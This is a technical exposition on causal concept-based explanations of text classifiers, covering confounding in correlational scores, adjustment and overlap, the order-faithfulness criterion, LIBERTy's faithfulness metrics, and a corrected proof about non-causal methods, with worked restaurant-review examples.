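The first sum is the causal effect given by the back-door formula. The other two depend on how the confounders are distributed among texts with and without C. A larger collection with the same proportions has the same error, and Reber and colleagues stress that even unlimited data would not fix it.

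### Three concepts in the wrong order

Suppose a classifier gives each review the score

0.6 × food + 0.3 × ambiance + 0.1 × service,

where each concept is 1 if the review praises it and 0 if the review criticises it. Each is positive in half the reviews. Ambiance is unrelated to the other two, but food and service agree in 90% of reviews. A hundred reviews then divide up as follows.

| Food | Service | Reviews | Average score |
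|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 45 | 0.85 |
| good | poor | 5 | 0.75 |
| poor | good | 5 | 0.25 |
| poor | poor | 45 | 0.15 |

Each average includes 0.15 from ambiance, which is good in half the reviews in every row. The 50 reviews with good service average (45 × 0.85 + 5 × 0.25) / 50 = 0.79, and the 50 with poor service average (5 × 0.75 + 45 × 0.15) / 50 = 0.21. CONEXP for service is therefore 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58. The decomposition gives the same number. Food is good in 90% of the reviews with good service and 10% of those with poor service, so the score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58.

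| Concept | Causal effect | CONEXP |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Ambiance | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Service | 0.1 | 0.58 |

Service ranks above ambiance, although changing the ambiance would change the output three times as much as changing the service would. The score for ambiance is exactly right, but its rank is wrong because two other concepts are correlated.

Agreement below 90% can also cause this. If food and service agree in a fraction *a* of the reviews, CONEXP for service is 0.1 + 0.6 × (2*a* − 1), which exceeds 0.3 when *a* is above two thirds. Food scores higher than service unless the two agree in every review, in which case both score 0.7.

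Food keeps its lead only because praise for food and praise for service are equally common. Suppose instead that 10% of reviews praise the food, half of those also praise the service, and no other reviews praise the service. Food now scores 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65. All the reviews that praise the service also praise the food, compared with about 5% of the rest. Service therefore scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.67 and ranks first, even though its effect is a sixth of food's.

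A negative correlation can change the sign of a score. If food and service agreed in only 10% of reviews, service would score 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.38. Good service would appear to lower the output, because it would usually accompany bad food.

Comparing reviews with equal food quality removes the confounding. In the table, good service adds 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 when the food is good and 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1 when the food is poor. The adjusted effect is therefore 0.1, and service returns to third place.

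This adjustment works only if the food labels are accurate. Suppose a labeller gets 10% of them wrong at random. Among reviews labelled "good food", the food is actually good in 99% of those with good service but only 50% of those with poor service. Adjusting for the label therefore gives service a score of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.39, still ahead of ambiance. Such errors are likely in practice. Abraham and colleagues tested an adjusted method called S-Learner, which fits a regression that predicts the explained model's output from all the concept labels, then changes one label and takes the difference. For new reviews, they used labels from another classifier.

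### A learned shortcut or a distorted estimate

Researchers use the word "confounding" for two situations that call for opposite responses. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that judges whether news articles are positive or negative. Liberal commentators may write harshly about conservative politicians, and conservative commentators about liberal ones, so the names in an article correlate with its adjectives. If a correlational score links mentions of one politician to negative predictions, an editor could conclude that the classifier is politically biased, even if it responds only to the adjectives.

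The editor could also be right. If most training articles about this politician were negative, the classifier may have learned to lower its output when the name appears. Replacing the name and keeping the adjectives would then raise the output. The link between name and tone may be spurious, but the name still affects the prediction, so a faithful explanation has to report it.

If the classifier ignores the name, the swap changes nothing. The correlation then exists only in the articles that the editor used to compute the score, and a faithful explanation must leave it out. CONEXP can be the same whether or not the classifier uses the name.

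Goyal and colleagues' image experiments contain both situations. For the networks trained on red and green bars, the table compares CONEXP with the true effect of recolouring a bar. The last column shows the calculated CONEXP that a perfect classifier would have if it ignored colour, on images with the same proportions and equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | CONEXP | CONEXP if colour were ignored |
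|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

In the row with 60% and 40%, the network ignored colour, so the whole score of 0.21 is distortion. In the other rows, the network had learned to use colour, and CONEXP exaggerated how much it did. The last two columns are nearly equal in every row, so CONEXP depended mostly on how the images were coloured and hardly at all on whether the network used colour.

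The results were similar for photographs. Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object, such as a dog, onto pictures of bathrooms and showers. They chose these scenes because networks easily confuse them, and networks learned to ignore the object when the scenes were easy to tell apart. When the object appeared in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, its true effect was 0.13 and CONEXP was 0.23. When it appeared in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, its true effect was 0.69 and CONEXP was 0.84.

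They also trained networks to sort celebrity portraits into men and women, and varied how often each group had blonde hair. No true counterfactual portraits exist, so they used an image generator to change the hair colour. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men were blonde, the estimated effect of hair colour was 0.05 and CONEXP was 0.15. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the estimated effect was 0.52 and CONEXP was 0.75.

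CONEXP was too high in all of these settings and in another series with coloured digits. But the experiments date from 2019 and use only images. They also score one concept at a time, so they show errors in the size of an effect, not in the ranking of concepts. In text, CONEXP can also be too low, as Feder and colleagues found in seven of nine comparisons. Part of that gap arises because their reference effect averages the absolute change in each text, while opposite changes can cancel in CONEXP.

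### Varying the correlation in text

Reber and colleagues isolated the distortion by keeping a sentiment classifier the same while changing the mix of film reviews. They sorted the reviews into four groups by length and sentiment, then drew eleven samples of equal size from these groups. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

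The researchers expected length to have almost no effect on this classifier. Their estimates stayed near zero when they used reviews that a language model had lengthened or shortened, but CONEXP rose steeply with the correlation between length and sentiment. For a perfect classifier that ignored length, CONEXP would go from 0 in the first sample to 0.5 when 75% of the positive reviews were long, and to 1 in the last sample. The classifier was the same for every sample, so the rise came from the choice of reviews.

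Reber and colleagues also examined reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. Critics often say these models favour long answers. For several leading reward models, CONEXP gave much larger effects than the rewriting method for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the apparent preference for length may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. This evidence is weaker than the film-review test because nobody knows the true effects and the rewritten answers are approximations.

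A different design keeps the data fixed and varies the model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or neither. Some surface patterns in the training data go with particular labels, such as negation words like "never" in the hypothesis with contradiction, and shared words with implication. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten such patterns and tested whether two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had learned to rely on them.

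The researchers first checked, without any intervention, whether the model predicted a pattern's usual label unusually often in examples where the pattern was present but that label was wrong. All ten patterns passed on both models. Then they had another language model edit each pattern out of the examples while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and measured how far the probability of the usual label fell. Nine patterns passed this test for BERT, but only six did for RoBERTa.

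Both models were trained on the same data, so the correlation between pattern and label was the same for both. Three patterns affected BERT's predictions but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's. A score based only on the training data could not have shown this difference, and the check without intervention did not show it either.

Ravuru and Srivastava also give each pattern's odds ratio, which measures how much the pattern raises the odds of its label in the data. Ranking the ten patterns by odds ratio gives a very different order from ranking them by the average fall in probability:

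| Pattern | Odds ratio | Fall in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite absolute words ("all", "never") in the two sentences | 8.05 | 10.1 |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | 5.39 | 6.8 |
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | 15.0 |
| More than half the words shared | 3.18 | 13.2 |

Across all ten patterns, the rank correlation is about −0.3. With so few patterns, this is compatible with no relationship, but it does not support using the odds ratio as a guide to what the model relies on. The falls in probability also cannot always be attributed to a single pattern, because the editing model removed patterns together when several occurred in the same example. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each figure as an upper bound.

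Another way to detect a learned shortcut is to reverse the correlation behind it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) inserts artificial clues into texts, trains classifiers on two sets where a clue predicts the label with different strengths, and tests them on a set where the correlation is reversed. A classifier that relies on the clue should do badly on the reversed set, unlike one that ignores it. This test shows whether the shortcut affects accuracy, but it doesn't measure the clue's effect on an individual prediction.

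### Adjusting for too much

Leaving out a confounder can distort a score. Gat and colleagues warn against trying to prevent this by holding every other recorded variable fixed, since some of those variables may be mediators or colliders.

A variable's role depends on which effect the analyst wants to measure. In the news example, Feder and colleagues note that the politician in an article affects the writer's choice of adjectives. The politician is therefore a confounder when the analyst measures the effect of the adjectives, and the analyst should hold the politician fixed. If the analyst instead measures the effect of the politician, the adjectives are a mediator, and holding them fixed leaves only the direct effect. The direct effect is the right measure for the editor's question about bias against the name. It doesn't show how different the predictions would be if the articles were about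 someone else.

Recent work on language models uses both definitions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses the direct effect of a concept, which is the result of changing it while every other concept keeps its value. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses the total effect. It generates texts such as CVs from explicit causal graphs and lets a change in one concept alter the concepts that depend on it. When one concept causes another, an explanation that matches one definition can fail a test based on the other.

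Ravuru and Srivastava's work on film reviews contains a less obvious case. They tested 13 patterns made of sentiment words, such as "superb" and "excellent", and found that removing them changed BERT's output by less than one percentage point on average. They conclude that BERT does not exploit these patterns. But their editing procedure had to preserve the label, so a review that lost "superb" had to remain positive. The words affect the prediction largely by making the review positive, so keeping it positive removes most of their effect. The experiment therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words when the sentiment stays the same, not that the words have no influence.

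**Holding a collider fixed** can change the sign of a score. Take the classifier with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again, and suppose a website publishes only reviews by diners who would return. Diners return if the food or the ambiance was good. The published reviews include three equally common combinations: both good, only the food good, and only the ambiance good.

The food is good in half the published reviews with good ambiance and in all those with poor ambiance, since a diner who found both poor would not return. This difference lowers CONEXP for ambiance by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The service, which usually matches the food, lowers it by another 0.04. CONEXP is therefore 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.04 = −0.04, so ambiance appears to have a slight negative effect when its real effect is 0.3.

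*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* includes this kind of selection among the processes that create its artificial correlations. In the restaurant example, comparing only published reviews with good food restores the correct effect of 0.3. This works only if the analyst has recorded the food quality and knows that it matters.

### Too few texts in which the concepts come apart

Adjustment needs both reviews with good service and reviews with poor service at each level of food quality, a condition statisticians call overlap. A stronger correlation between two concepts leaves less overlap, so adjustment becomes hardest when CONEXP is most misleading.

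Suppose we have 1,000 reviews, and differences in style make the classifier's outputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 among reviews with the same concept labels. If food and service agree in 90% of the reviews, 50 reviews have good food and poor service and 50 have the reverse. The estimated adjusted effect of service is then about 0.10 ± 0.04 (95% margin of error). If they agree in 99%, only five reviews of each kind remain, and the estimate is about 0.10 ± 0.12, so the effect could be positive or negative.

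CONEXP does not have this difficulty. With 99% agreement, it gives a precise estimate for service (0.69 ± 0.03), but of the wrong quantity, so a narrow margin of error is not evidence that a score is causal.

In one sample of Reber and colleagues' film reviews, 95% of positive reviews were long and 95% of negative ones were short, which left 228 short positive reviews and 228 long negative ones. The final sample had neither kind, so there was no overlap. An analyst could not compare long and short reviews of the same sentiment, and therefore could not adjust for sentiment.

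A regression such as S-Learner still produces an estimate when some combinations of concepts are rare or missing, because it assumes a mathematical form for the model's behaviour and extends that form to those combinations. This can work well if the classifier adds up its concepts. But suppose a classifier ignores service when the food is poor and subtracts 0.5 for poor service when the food is good. If no review in the collection combines good food with poor service, the penalty affects none of the observed outputs, and any estimate of it comes from the assumed form.

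Editing texts can supply the missing combinations, which is the main practical advantage of intervention over adjustment, although it still requires finding enough texts to edit. The pattern with the highest odds ratio in Ravuru and Srivastava's study, 10.01, was "always", "all" or "every" in the premise together with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It failed their test on both BERT and RoBERTa, and they take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. However, the pattern occurred in only 1% of the contradictions, and the test used 27 pairs of original and edited texts. Probability fell by 7.4 points on average, more than it did for two of the patterns that passed on BERT. The pattern may well affect the predictions, and the contrast between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence for their conclusion.

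Editing a concept can also understate its effect when the concept is correlated with another. *Walk the Talk?* gives the example of a question that mentions a person's race and name. If the two were correlated in a language model's training data, the model may still infer the race from the name after the race is deleted. Its answer may then stay the same even though race affects it, and the measured effect would be too small. Replacing the stated race with another is less vulnerable to this problem, because the model can use the stated race instead of guessing. Another remedy, which *Walk the Talk?* proposes, is to change race and name together, but that would measure their combined effect without showing how much is due to each.

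## Order-faithfulness: what the criterion demands and what it permits

In the restaurant example, CONEXP ranked service above ambiance, although changing the ambiance had three times the effect. Gat and colleagues propose order-faithfulness, a criterion that rules out such errors.

### The definition

The criterion compares two changes, concept C₁ from c₁ to c₁′ and concept C₂ from c₂ to c₂′. For an explained model f and a data-generating process G, an explanation method S is order-faithful if

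E[S(f, C₁, c₁, c₁′)] > E[S(f, C₂, c₂, c₂′)] ⟺ CaCE(C₁, c₁ → c₁′) > CaCE(C₂, c₂ → c₂′).

S is the score that the method computes from a dataset, and E is its average over the datasets that G could produce. The criterion requires one change to have a higher expected score than another exactly when its causal concept effect is larger.

The definition ranks changes, and two changes may involve the same concept because a concept can have several values. Abraham and colleagues measured the following average effects, in stars, for a BERT model they had trained to rate restaurant reviews. "Unmentioned" means the review expresses no opinion on the concept.

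| | Negative to positive | Negative to unmentioned | Positive to unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.90 | +1.00 | −0.82 |
| Service | +1.42 | +0.89 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | +1.27 | +0.79 | −0.50 |
| Noise | +0.75 | +0.44 | −0.23 |

Turning a complaint into praise changes the star rating more for service than for ambiance, but deleting praise lowers it slightly more for ambiance. "Service matters more than ambiance" is therefore an incomplete claim unless the changes being compared are specified.

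The condition is an "if and only if", so it also covers ties. If two changes have equal effects, their expected scores must be equal too. A method that gives 0.01 to one concept the model ignores and 0 to another therefore fails the criterion.

If the condition holds for every pair of changes, the expected score is a strictly increasing function of the causal effect. Any such function satisfies the criterion, so, as Gat and colleagues point out, the scores need not estimate the effects accurately or even be proportional to them.

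The definition also treats the model's output as a single number. If a classifier returns a probability for each star rating, an analyst has to choose a number to represent the output, such as the average rating or the probability of five stars. The order of two effects can depend on that choice.

### Necessary, with a qualification

Gat and colleagues argue that a method must be order-faithful to be faithful. In their view, a method that ranks one concept above another with a larger effect does not accurately reflect how the model reasons. In their example, one must know whether a hiring model gives more weight to gender than to experience to judge whether it is fair, and a method that ranks the two in the wrong order gives the wrong answer.

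The argument is convincing when the effects are far apart, but less so when they are close. Suppose the true effects of improving the food, the ambiance and the noise are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.04, and three methods report these expected scores:

| | Food | Ambiance | Noise | Order-faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | |
| Method A | 5 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Method B | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.05 | no |
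| Method C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |

Method A passes even though it scores food as two and a half times as important as ambiance, when the true ratio is ten. Method B is the better explanation for almost any practical purpose, since none of its scores is off by more than 0.01, yet it fails. So the criterion is necessary only if faithfulness means getting every comparison right, however small the difference. B is very nearly faithful in the graded sense that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for.

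If every score is within e of the true effect, a method will order two changes correctly when their effects differ by more than 2e. *TimeSAE* (2026), which explains models of time series, uses order-faithfulness in a theorem about approximate counterfactuals. Its proof sketch describes the condition as errors smaller than the effects. That would not be enough here, because Method B's errors of 0.01 are much smaller than the effects of 0.04 and 0.05 but still reverse their order.

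Some uses of an explanation depend on only some of the pairs. Order-faithfulness treats a list of scores as a ranking, but Shanklin and colleagues observe that the list can also be read as only identifying a top group. Their main case is the notice in which a US lender must state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. If a notice names four of ten factors, and means only that these four had the largest effects, its accuracy depends on the 24 pairs made up of a named factor and an unnamed one. The other 21 pairs could all be in the wrong order without making the notice wrong.

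### Why it is not sufficient

An order-faithful method can still leave out much of what a user wants to know. Method A's scores don't reliably measure the size of an effect. They also have no fixed zero, because adding 10 to every score preserves the order, so an auditor cannot tell from a score of 10 whether a hiring model uses gender at all. One remedy is to have the method score a change that does nothing, such as changing service from positive to positive, and compare the other scores with that score.

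Scores for different models are not comparable either. Gat and colleagues mention model selection as a use for order-faithfulness, and describe developers ranking models by their vulnerability to gender bias. But the definition holds the model fixed, so a method could multiply its scores by 10 for one model and by 1 for another and remain order-faithful for both. Ranking the models by their gender scores would then be meaningless. Estimates of the effect itself provide the common scale that developers need.

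The criterion also ignores individual effects that cancel out on average. If loud music raises some predictions and lowers others so that its CaCE is zero, an order-faithful method must give it the same expected score as a concept the classifier ignores. A method that detected the music's influence on individual reviews and gave the music a higher expected score would fail.

Nor does the right order reveal the steps behind an output, since networks that work differently inside can have identical effects.

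### Signed and absolute order

The definition compares signed CaCE values. Suppose a complaint about the food changes the predicted rating by −0.6 and praise for the music changes it by +0.1. Since +0.1 is greater than −0.6, an order-faithful method must give the music the higher score, although the complaint has six times the influence. Most readers of a list of "important" concepts would expect the opposite order.

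Reversing a change also reverses the signed order. In Abraham and colleagues' measurements, food comes first among changes from negative to positive. Among changes from positive to negative, noise comes first at −0.75, followed by effects of −1.27 and −1.42, and food comes last at −1.90. Food comes last even though BERT relies on it no less than in the first comparison.

For a ranking by strength of influence, one can put absolute values around both the expected scores and the effects in the definition. Neither version implies the other, as three possible sets of scores for the complaint and the music show:

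| Score for complaint (effect −0.6) | Score for music (effect +0.1) | Signed order | Absolute order |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +0.1 | right | right |
| +0.6 | +0.1 | wrong | right |
| −0.2 | +0.3 | right | wrong |

A method that reports only magnitudes, as in the second row, can therefore fail Gat and colleagues' definition even if it ranks effects perfectly by strength. Which order to use depends on the question. A restaurant owner choosing between two improvements wants the signed order, because a change that lowers the rating is worse than one that does nothing. An auditor checking whether a model relies on gender wants the absolute order, because a large effect in either direction is a concern.

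### Right on average, wrong in most datasets

Because the definition uses expected scores, an order-faithful method can also give the wrong order on most datasets. Suppose better food has an effect of 0.3 and better service an effect of 0.2. A method always reports 0.2 for service. For food, it reports 0.1 in nine datasets out of ten and 2.1 in the tenth, which averages 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.3. Both expected scores match the true effects, so the method is order-faithful, but someone with only one dataset has a 90% chance of getting the wrong order.

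A method can also fail even though it usually gets the order right. If the score for food is 0.3 in nine datasets and −1.0 in the tenth, the order is right 90% of the time, but the method fails because the average is 0.17.

These examples depend on rare, extreme scores, but milder, ordinary sampling error can also reverse the order of two effects. If the effects differ by 0.01 and the estimated difference is normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.04, the estimated order is wrong in about 40% of datasets. More texts would reduce that share, but they would not correct a score whose expected order is wrong. Gat and colleagues' proof about which methods satisfy the criterion covers only the expected order, so it does not guarantee a correct ranking from any particular collection of reviews.

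### From a criterion to a measurement

Nobody can check the definition directly, because it refers to all possible datasets and gives only a yes-or-no answer. Toker and colleagues turned it into a score between 0 and 1 for their benchmark LIBERTy, which supplies reference counterfactuals for generated texts.

The **local measure** takes one text and two changes to it. The explained model returns a probability for each class, so each change has a reference effect on each class. The explanation method also gives each change one number per class. For each class, the measure subtracts the second change's reference effect from the first's and does the same with the explanation's numbers. It then counts the classes in which the two differences have the same sign.

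Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive, and the two changes to a review are making the waiter friendly and adding a complaint about noise (the numbers are invented):

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect, friendly waiter | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Reference effect, noise complaint | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| **Reference difference** | **−0.40** | **+0.05** | **+0.35** |
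| Explanation, friendly waiter | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Explanation, noise complaint | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| **Explanation difference** | **−0.30** | **−0.10** | **+0.40** |

The signs agree for negative and positive but not for neutral, so the local order-faithfulness is 2/3. Toker and colleagues average this score over the texts that have reference counterfactuals for both changes, then over all pairs of changes. They generate counterfactuals for three randomly chosen changes to each test text, which gives three comparisons per text.

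Besides being graded, this differs from Gat and colleagues' definition by comparing individual effects instead of averages over texts, so errors on some reviews can't cancel opposite errors on others. It also gives every comparison the same weight, so the mistake in the neutral class, where the true difference is only 0.05, counts as much as a mistake in the negative class would.

The measure is defined as the share of entries that "agree in sign", with no separate rule for ties. A difference of zero is neither positive nor negative, so it should not match one that is. Toker and colleagues' results support this reading. One method, which asks a language model to rewrite the text, scored only 0.10 in explaining Llama-3.1 on a disease-detection task. The likely reason is that many rewrites left the prediction unchanged, so both changes scored zero and these ties counted as disagreements. It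 is hard to believe that the method reversed nine orders out of ten.

**The chance level** is 0.5 when there are no ties, because a method that assigns scores at random is equally likely to rank either change higher. Ties lower this level. If the true effects always differ, but a method scores the two changes equally in a fifth of the comparisons and orders the rest at random, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A method that assigns zero to everything scores 0. A local score below 0.5 may therefore mean that a method often detects no difference, not that it tends to reverse the order.

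The **global measure** ranks whole concepts by absolute effect. For each change, Toker and colleagues compute the CaCE for every class and add up the absolute values. They then average these sums over all the changes to a concept to get its reference importance. The score is the share of concept pairs that the explanation orders the same way as the reference.

Abraham and colleagues' figures for BERT can serve as an example if we treat the model as having one output instead of several classes. The reference importance of food is (1.90 + 1.00 + 0.82) / 3 = 1.24. Service gets 0.92, ambiance 0.85 and noise 0.47. An explanation that ranks the concepts as food, ambiance, service and noise orders five of the six pairs correctly and scores 0.83.

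A random ranking again averages 0.5, but a single one can easily score higher. LIBERTy's tasks have seven or eight concepts. Seven concepts form 21 pairs, and a random ranking gets at least 14 of them right about one time in five. A global score of 0.67 for one model on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

The local and global measures can disagree completely. A method that reports every effect at its correct size but with the wrong sign gets a perfect global score if its scores are converted to importances in the same way as the reference effects. Its local score is 0, because it reverses the sign of every difference. Like the absolute causal concept effect, the global measure lets opposite effects cancel. Toker and colleagues avoid this in a separate sensitivity score by taking absolute values within each text first, but they use that score to compare explained models,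 not to grade explanations.

### Error distance and rank correlation

Error distance measures how far an explanation is from the reference effect in size and direction. Abraham and colleagues introduced three versions. Here, y is the vector of reference effects, with one entry per class, and m is the explanation's vector of estimated effects.

- **L2 distance** is ‖y − m‖, the ordinary straight-line distance between the vectors. It responds to errors in both size and direction.
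- **Cosine distance** is 1 − (y · m) / (‖y‖ ‖m‖). It depends only on direction, so doubling every number in the explanation does not change it.
- **Norm difference** is | ‖y‖ − ‖m‖ |, the difference in length. It ignores direction, so an explanation with every sign reversed can have a norm difference of zero.

For the friendly waiter above, y is (−0.30, 0.10, 0.20) and m is (−0.20, 0.00, 0.20). The L2 distance is 0.14, the cosine distance 0.06 and the norm difference 0.09. Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three, here 0.10. Chance level is 0.5 for order-faithfulness, but error distance has no fixed chance level. As a baseline, Abraham and colleagues used a random explainer, whose estimated effect is the difference between two random probability vectors.

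Error distance makes sense only if the explanation's numbers are in the same units as the model's output. Toker and colleagues recommend order-faithfulness partly because it also works for methods whose scores have an arbitrary scale. The table shows several measures for methods A, B and C from earlier. With one output, the L2 distance is the absolute error.

| | Mean absolute error | Pairs in the right order | Kendall rank correlation | Pearson correlation |
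|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (5, 2, 1) | 2.47 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Method B (0.50, 0.04, 0.05) | 0.01 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Method C (0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | undefined |

Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, it equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs in the right order, so the global measure is the same quantity on a different scale. For example, a global score of 0.75 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.5. The two measures treat ties differently. Method C gets 0 on both, which is chance level for Kendall's measure but the worst possible score for order-faithfulness.

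Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores come to a straight-line function of the effects. Method B's mistake barely lowers it because the large effect of food dominates the calculation. One criterion that Shanklin and colleagues analyse uses Pearson's correlation to compare summed word scores with the change in output when those words are removed. *Walk the Talk?* also compares whole vectors instead of pairs. It defines faithfulness as the alignment between the causal effects of the concepts in a question and the probabilities that the model's explanations cite each concept as an influence. These probabilities are not in the same units as the effects, so here too the absolute size of a score does not indicate the size of an effect.

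## The theorem that correlational explanations can be reversed by a hidden confounder

Gat and colleagues support their criterion with a theorem that compares two kinds of explanation method. An approximated counterfactual method runs the explained model on stand-ins for the counterfactual texts and averages the changes in its output. A non-causal method uses only observed texts, the model's predictions for them, and the labels of the concept it is scoring. The theorem has two parts:

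1. The approximated counterfactual method is order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of changes.
2. For every non-causal method and every data-generating process, there is a slightly modified process, a model and a pair of changes for which the method is not order-faithful.

### The two definitions

Suppose a concept C changes to the value c′ in a review x. Let x(c′) be the true counterfactual text and x̃(c′) the stand-in. Gat and colleagues call the stand-in an approximated counterfactual if

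f(x̃(c′)) = f(x(c′)) + ε, where E[ε] = 0.

If the review already has the value c′, the stand-in is the review itself and there is no error. The definition restricts only the model's output, so a clumsy rewrite or another diner's review qualifies as long as the errors in the prediction average out to zero. The method's score for changing C from c to c′ is the average of f(x̃(c′)) − f(x̃(c)) over the dataset.

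A non-causal method is any function of the observed triplets (x, f(x), C(x)), where x is the text, f(x) is the prediction and C(x) is the label of the treated concept. The function can be as simple as CONEXP or arbitrarily complex, but the triplets contain no predictions for texts outside the dataset.

### Part one

The proof takes three lines. The expected score of an approximated counterfactual method is

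E[f(x̃(c′))] − E[f(x̃(c))]

= E[f(x(c′))] − E[f(x(c))], because the errors average zero,

= E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)] = CaCE(C, c → c′).

If a method's expected scores equal the causal effects, they also rank the features in the same order as those effects. Equality is stronger than order-faithfulness because the method also gets the size of each effect right on average.

The conclusion of part one follows almost directly from its assumption. An approximated counterfactual by definition gives the right prediction on average, and the effect is the difference between two such averages. We therefore learn nothing about a real method from part one until someone shows that the method's errors average zero.

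### Part two

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same observations but have opposite causal orders. A non-causal method gives the same expected scores in both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

Take any data-generating process and model f. If the method already ranks some pair of changes wrongly, the proof is complete. Otherwise, let C₁ be a concept that no other concept causes, and suppose its effect exceeds that of C₂ by d.

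1. **Add a hidden variable C₀ that fixes C₁.** C₁ equals c₁ whenever C₀ = 0, and c₁′ whenever C₀ = 1. If C₁ has further values, they occur when C₀ = 2. The probabilities of C₀ are chosen so that every value of C₁ is as common as before, which leaves the texts unchanged.
2. **Add two terms to the model.** The new model is f′(x) = f(x) − 2d × 1[C₁ = c₁′] + 2d × 1[C₀ = 1], where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.
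3. **Observe.** C₁ = c₁′ exactly when C₀ = 1, so the two terms always cancel. Every observed text gets the same prediction from f′ as from f.
4. **Intervene on C₁.** This changes C₁ but not C₀. Under do(C₁ = c₁′) the first added term is −2d for every text, and under do(C₁ = c₁) it is zero. The term with C₀ has the same average in both cases and drops out. The effect of C₁ falls by 2d.
5. **Intervene on C₂.** This changes neither C₀ nor C₁, so the added terms still cancel and the effect of C₂ stays the same.

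The effect of C₁ is larger by d in the first situation and smaller by d in the second. More data would not help the non-causal method tell them apart, because both situations have the same distribution of observations.

Suppose the original model is f = 0.2 + 0.3 × food + 0.2 × service, where each concept is 1 if good and 0 if poor. Food and service are each good in half the reviews, independently of each other. Better food then has an effect of 0.3 and better service an effect of 0.2, so d = 0.1 and the added terms are −0.2 and +0.2.

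| Food | C₀ | Service | f | f′ | Occurs without intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 0 | poor | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| poor | 0 | good | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes |
| good | 1 | poor | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| good | 1 | good | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes |
| good | 0 | poor | 0.5 | 0.3 | no |
| good | 0 | good | 0.7 | 0.5 | no |
| poor | 1 | poor | 0.2 | 0.4 | no |
| poor | 1 | good | 0.4 | 0.6 | no |

The models agree on the first four rows, the only ones an observer can collect, so CONEXP is 0.3 for food and 0.2 for service whichever model produced the predictions.

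Under do(food = good), all four rows with good food are equally common, and f′ averages (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. Under do(food = poor), it averages (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.4. The effect of food on f′ is therefore 0.1. The effect of service is still 0.2, so service should now rank first.

### A slip in the printed formula

The formula in step 2 differs from the one in the preprint, which reads

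f′(x) = f(x) − 2d × 1[C₁ = c₁] + 2d × 1[C₀ = 0].

These terms also cancel in all observed data, but they change the effect in the wrong direction. The first term is −2d under do(C₁ = c₁) and zero under do(C₁ = c₁′), so moving from c₁ to c₁′ adds 2d to the effect. In the example, f′ would average 0.7 under do(food = good) and 0.2 under do(food = poor). The effect of food would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, and the order would not change.

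The mistake is in the last calculation of the proof, which treats the effect of the change on the indicator 1[C₁ = c₁] as +1. The indicator goes from 1 to 0, so the effect is −1. The same calculation refers to C₀ = 1 although the formula has C₀ = 0, which suggests that Gat and colleagues meant to use the other pair of indicators. Using c₁′ and C₀ = 1, as in step 2, corrects the calculation, and the theorem still holds.

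The construction needs another small repair when concepts share an unrecorded cause, as they do in the restaurant graph. The proof draws C₀ from fixed probabilities. If C₀ then determined the food regardless of the circumstances of the visit, food and service would no longer be correlated, and an observer could notice the difference. We can instead let the circumstances determine C₀ and let C₀ determine the food. This preserves the old correlations, and steps 2 to 5 work as before.

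### Which methods the theorem covers

By definition, a non-causal method has the labels of only one concept. The proof also works against methods that adjust for other concepts, such as S-Learner, which regresses on all the concept labels, because the construction preserves the joint distribution of the text, the prediction and every recorded label.

Correlational explanations would still fail in this example if C₀ were recorded. The model f′ can be written as 0.2 + 0.1 × food + 0.2 × C₀ + 0.2 × service. Food and C₀ agree in every review, so a regression can identify only the sum of their coefficients, 0.3. Adjusting for C₀ requires reviews with good food and C₀ = 0, and none exist. The counterexample is therefore an extreme case of missing overlap and does not support preferring adjustment to CONEXP.

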